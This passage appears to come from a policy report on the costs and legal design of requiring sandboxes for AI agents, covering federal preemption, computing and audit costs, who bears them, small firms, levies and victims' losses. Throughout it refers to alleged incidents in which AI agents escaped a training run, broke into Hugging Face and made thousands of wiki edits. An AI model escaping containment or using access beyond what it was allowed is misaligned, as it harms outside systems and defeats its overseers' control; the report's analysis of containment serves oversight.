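But the override would take effect as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish a federal safety framework and hire an auditor. If courts decided the override covered existing laws, California could not enforce its framework requirement during that year, and no federal requirement would replace it. The bill also does not specify what happens to the override if a court strikes down the federal disclosure rules, for instance as a violation of free speech. Congress could avoid both problems by making each part of the override take effect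 only when the matching federal duty does, and end if that duty ends.

The bill could also allow a state to require containment but limit how the state enforces it. A state rule that test machines must stay offline is not a rule about disclosure, auditing or reporting, so the bill might not override it. The bill might also leave California's proposed shutdown power in place, because the clause that makes the federal procedure exclusive applies only to federal officials. But the override covers the assessment of a developer's safety practices by anyone "other than its developer", which includes a state inspector. California might therefore be able to require a sandbox and punish a company whose agents escaped, but not to send anyone to check the sandbox beforehand.

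## Working out who pays

Sandboxes, inspectors and interrupted tests cost money. The law decides which company gets the bill, but that company may pass the cost on to its customers through higher prices or to its investors through lower profits. If containment is too weak and an agent damages other people's systems, the owners of those systems pay instead.

### The costs of containment

| Cost | What makes it grow | Evidence |
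|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | The number of tasks | Researchers' measurements, mostly on small sets of tasks |
| Engineering | The number of environments to build and maintain | A staffing figure from Anthropic, with no price attached |
| Audits | The number of firms, and how often auditors visit | Official EU estimates for a different kind of duty |
| Slower research and delayed releases | The length of each pause | Lengths reported by OpenAI and Anthropic, with no price attached |
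| Tasks an isolated agent cannot do | The strictness of the isolation | Individual examples |

A mandate costs companies only what they would not have spent anyway. OpenAI already had a sandbox in July, so a law requiring one would have cost it almost nothing. Keeping a person on duty throughout each test might be a new expense. California alleges that when an agent escaped from a training run on September 20, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes but the run continued for two more hours until staff stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five people. At $400,000 each, they would cost $2 million a year. An automatic stop would need fewer staff but interrupt more harmless runs.

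**Computing.** The cheapest common sandbox is a container, which separates programs but lets them share the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which isolates it better but uses more memory. *Docker Containers vs. Virtual Machines* (2026), a review of earlier studies, finds that containers often do calculations at nearly full speed, while the slowdown in a virtual machine depends on the task. In one of those studies, virtual machines took seconds to start and stop, while containers took milliseconds.

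An agent spends much of its time waiting for the model, so a slower sandbox may make little difference to the user. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes healthcare agents running in gVisor, software that stands between a container and the host computer. gVisor adds roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection, while the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files takes 20% to 40% longer, but the agents rarely wait for files. These are the developers' own approximate figures.

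*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) measured the slowdown from a much stricter design, in which a second virtual machine handles everything the agent sends or stores. The team ran 12 tasks six times each, and the average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Local work took 33% longer, but calls to the model made up more than 70% of the total time. A protected log added another 4%, mainly because each new outside connection had to wait about a quarter of a second. The agent already ran in a sandbox before the change, so the 7% covers only the time added by the stricter design. The team used a small development board and expects server hardware to do better.

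For short jobs, starting the sandbox can take longer than using it. *Readie* (2026) replayed the code an agent had written for 1,084 data-analysis tasks. Starting the standard sandboxes took 1.23 of the 4.40 hours, or 28%, and the paper's faster design cut this to 0.14 hours. A cloud host may also have to set aside memory that nobody is using, because agents' memory use rises and falls sharply and, *ParaCell* (2026) reports, containers based on virtual machines adjust to this poorly.

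Companies can also choose weaker isolation to save money. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) presents a sandbox for training coding agents that separates files and programs without using containers, and cuts preparation time to 25% of what containers need. This may be sensible for harmless practice tasks, but if a law required only "a sandbox", a developer could use the same method for a hacking test.

**Engineering and lost work.** Anthropic has moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. If each costs $500,000 a year, together they cost $75 million a year. The headcount comes from the company and covers much more than containment. Moving existing staff adds nothing to the payroll, but Anthropic gives up whatever those engineers would otherwise have built.

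Some of the engineering goes into making an isolated agent useful again. In *Context Has a Price* (2026), a study of coding agents, one sandbox had no network connection and lacked the extra software the projects needed, so the agents could not run the projects' own tests. The tests did run in a second, equally isolated sandbox that included a read-only set of the necessary software, but somebody had to prepare that software for each task. This approach works when engineers can predict what an agent will need, but not for open-ended research on the web.

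Users also bear the inconvenience of sandboxes, which may explain why many avoid them. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) reports an informal survey of 80 people. Of the 68 who used AI coding agents, fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox. A follow-up comparison tested several sandboxes on 23 measures of convenience, such as whether files can move in and out, and Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel scored highest. A mandate that ignored convenience would probably lead many individuals to switch the sandbox off.

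The nearest official figures for the cost of audits and paperwork come from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. For a high-risk system worth about €170,000, such as hiring software, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs are between 5% and 9% of the system's value. A supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

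The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, predicted that the Act would cost Europe's economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the supporting study objected that such predictions relied on its highest figures, which assumed that a company had taken none of the required precautions. A similar dispute is likely over containment, because developers already isolate many of their tests and would count some of what they already spend on this as a cost of the law. Estimates for the American state laws would be even less useful, since a developer can comply with those laws without isolating anything.

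**Pauses.** OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Both companies reported how long they paused, but it is hard to convert that time into money. Suppose a developer pays $20 million a week for chips and can move half of them to other work. Over a two-week pause, the idle half costs $20 million. If the pause also delays a model that would have earned $40 million a month more than the old one, the developer loses about another $20 million.

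Society may lose less than that, because if customers buy from a rival during the delay, the rival gains much of what the developer loses. These pauses also followed accidents, so the losses resulted partly from poor containment. A mandate that prevented an escape could spare a developer a longer pause later.

### From the bill to the burden

Economists use elasticities to predict how buyers and sellers will share a new cost. If the elasticity of demand is 1, customers buy 1% less when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity of supply is 2, sellers offer 2% more when they receive 1% more. In a competitive market, when a small cost is added to every unit sold,

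users' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

with demand elasticity written as a positive number. With elasticities of 2 and 1, users bear 2 ÷ (2 + 1), or two thirds. If containment adds 30 cents to each $10 of agent work, the price rises by 20 cents and the sellers absorb 10.

These shares would be the same whether the law charged sellers or users. If it charged users the 30 cents directly, sellers would have to cut their price by 10 cents to keep enough customers, and users would still be 20 cents worse off. The shares do depend on the elasticities. If customers could easily go back to human staff, so that the elasticity of demand was 4, users would bear only a third of the cost.

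These elasticities are illustrative, and the formula fits some containment costs badly. It assumes a competitive market, but frontier AI may be far from competitive because a few large companies dominate it. The cost of isolating a developer's tests also does not rise with each unit the developer sells, so the formula is little help in working out who ends up paying that cost.

| Duty on | Who is billed | Who probably bears most of the cost |
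|---|---|---|
| A developer, to isolate its tests | The developer | Its investors at first, and later its customers if competitors have the same cost |
| A deployer, such as the retailer, to restrict its agent | The retailer | The retailer's owners if rivals without agents keep prices low, otherwise its shoppers |
| A user, to give a personal agent a separate account | The user | The user, mostly in time |

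Whom the law names may not affect how the cost is shared, but it often affects the total. If 10,000 retailers each spent $5,000 building the same restrictions for a rented agent, they would spend $50 million in total. The developer could have built those restrictions into the product once for $2 million. Each retailer would still have to decide whether its agent may change prices, because only the retailer knows what the agent is for. A duty on deployers therefore costs much less in total if developers supply strict default settings.

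### Small firms and competition

A fixed cost is a much heavier burden on a small company than on a large one. If audits, documents and a test environment cost $5 million a year, a firm with $10 million in annual revenue would spend half of it on them, while a firm with $70 billion would spend less than 0.01%. To recover the money, the small firm would have to charge each customer $500 more a year if it had 10,000 customers, while the large firm would need only five cents more from each of 100 million customers.

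This is the main basis for the criticism that mandates entrench the largest laboratories. There is evidence of a similar effect in privacy law. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in 2018. Within a week, the websites were using 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for their European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so concentration in that market rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained the most. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted in advertising.

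The objection is strongest against duties with a large fixed cost, such as yearly audits, and weak against a duty to check that a test machine is offline. If an automatic check cost $20,000 a year, the firm with $10 million in revenue would spend 0.2% of that revenue on it. Burdens that rise with use, such as the 7% delay in the *Airlock* tests, need not put small firms at a disadvantage either.

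The simplest reply is to exempt small firms. An analysis of SB 53 by a California Assembly committee reports that legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opponents' concerns. A $5 million cost is 1% of revenue for a firm at the $500 million threshold and 5% for one at $100 million, so California could have kept the lower threshold without ruining any firm. According to the law's findings, in AGORA's copy, smaller companies' models may need further legislation later.

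California's November recommendations, by contrast, propose that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to the Governor of California. Standards that apply to everyone must be cheap to meet, or they will have the effect that critics of mandates predict. SB 813, the state's law on independent verifiers, suggests one way to limit the cost. According to another California Assembly analysis of the bill, auditors would use a minimum standard based on existing law and an advanced one for systems that go well beyond it. Legislators could make only the minimum standard compulsory for small firms.

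Shared public test facilities could also reduce the fixed cost. If 100 small developers each need a secure environment for two weeks a year, building one for each developer at $1 million apiece would cost $100 million. Four shared environments, fully booked, could provide the same 200 weeks of testing. SB 53 provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to support research and safety testing. But a test facility needs isolation, monitoring and trained staff as well as computers. A mistake at a shared facility can also affect several developers at once, as happened with Irregular's facility.

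Small firms can already rent or download sandboxes instead of building them. *Tracekit Box* (2026) lists several, including E2B, a cloud service for agents; Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, which filters an agent's connections by website; and Nvidia's OpenShell, which checks outgoing requests against a policy. E2B uses Firecracker, software that starts a small virtual machine in a few hundred milliseconds or less, fast enough to give each job its own. These products answer much of the objection for ordinary agents, but they help less with hacking tests, where the model may find a flaw in the sandbox itself. Small firms would also depend on suppliers that include some of their competitors, so a law should let them use any sandbox that passes the required checks.

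### Subsidies and levies

CalMatters reports that California's expert panel has proposed paying for shared computing, through CalCompute, with a surcharge on the fees AI companies pay their auditors. During his campaign, Governor-elect Becerra supported funding CalCompute.

If 20 developers each paid auditors $5 million a year and the state added a 10% surcharge, the surcharge would raise $10 million a year. At $3 per chip-hour, that would buy about 3.3 million chip-hours, enough to run roughly 380 chips all year. This would help university researchers and small developers test models, but it would not let them train anything close to the frontier.

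Developers would probably bear nearly all of this surcharge. If the law makes audits compulsory, they cannot buy fewer when the price rises, so their elasticity of demand is close to zero and under the formula they bear the whole cost. But they could still cut back on voluntary checks. A levy on audits raises the price of something the state wants more of. A levy on AI revenue or on computing power used for training would avoid this problem and raise more money, because those sums are far larger than audit fees.

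Regulators need money too. A proposed California initiative, analysed by the state's Legislative Analyst's Office, would create an AI Safety Commission to regulate frontier developers. If each inspector costs $200,000 a year, ten inspectors for the largest developers would cost $2 million a year, and 231 inspectors investigating alarms across a million deployments would cost about $46 million. If taxpayers fund the inspectors, people who never use AI share the cost of making it safe. Fees on developers avoid this, but they should rise with a developer's size so they don't become another fixed cost.

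The case for public funding is stronger for small evaluators and open-source developers. Their work benefits people who pay them nothing, so they are unlikely to recover the cost of containment through prices. A grant could cover part of a secure test environment on condition that others may use it. Subsidising the largest developers would be hard to justify, because they can pay for their own precautions and earn most of the profit from the models.

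### What outsiders pay when containment fails

After the Hugging Face breach, the company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that researchers could build defences against such attacks (Jacobs, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*). This is the best-known figure from the breach, but it is not an estimate of the damage. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reported on July 27 that OpenAI had not agreed to the request or to releasing full records of what its agents did. A week later Delangue would say only that the two companies were having good talks.

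As an illustration using assumed figures, if 20 people at Hugging Face spent four weeks on the investigation and repairs at $150 an hour, staff time alone would have cost $480,000. The company's customers seem to have suffered little. IBTimes UK reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently linked to hacking benchmarks.

Victims may bear losses that a court would make someone else pay. Delangue told CNN that Hugging Face, with about 200 employees, had neither the resources nor the wish for a long legal fight with the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026). OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face should bear part of the loss, because the agents got in through two flaws in Hugging Face's own software for processing datasets, and many courts reduce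 a victim's damages if its carelessness contributed to the harm. A flaw alone does not prove carelessness, but arguing over whether Hugging Face was careless would make a case longer and more expensive.

Other victims have even less money for lawyers. Spending two minutes on each of the roughly 17,000 edits that OpenAI's agents allegedly made to DseWiki would take about 570 hours, and on many wikis volunteers would do that work. The state's complaint also describes incidents involving RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, where donors may pay some of the cost. None of these allegations has been tested in court.

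The California lawsuit would not necessarily compensate any of them. Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law go to public funds, not to victims. The state also wants OpenAI to return money or property it gained through unfair competition, but that would not cover a company's $480,000 repair bill, because OpenAI never received that money. Strict liability that covers purely financial losses would let victims recover such costs.

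Even that would not help a victim who can't identify the developer. For oil spills, the United States has a federal fund, financed by a tax on each barrel, that can pay for clean-up and damage when nobody can find the polluter or the polluter does not pay. A levy of one cent on every $100 of AI revenue would raise $10 million a year for a similar fund from an industry earning $100 billion. The fund should recover what it pays out whenever investigators trace an agent to its developer, because otherwise careful developers would pay for careless ones.
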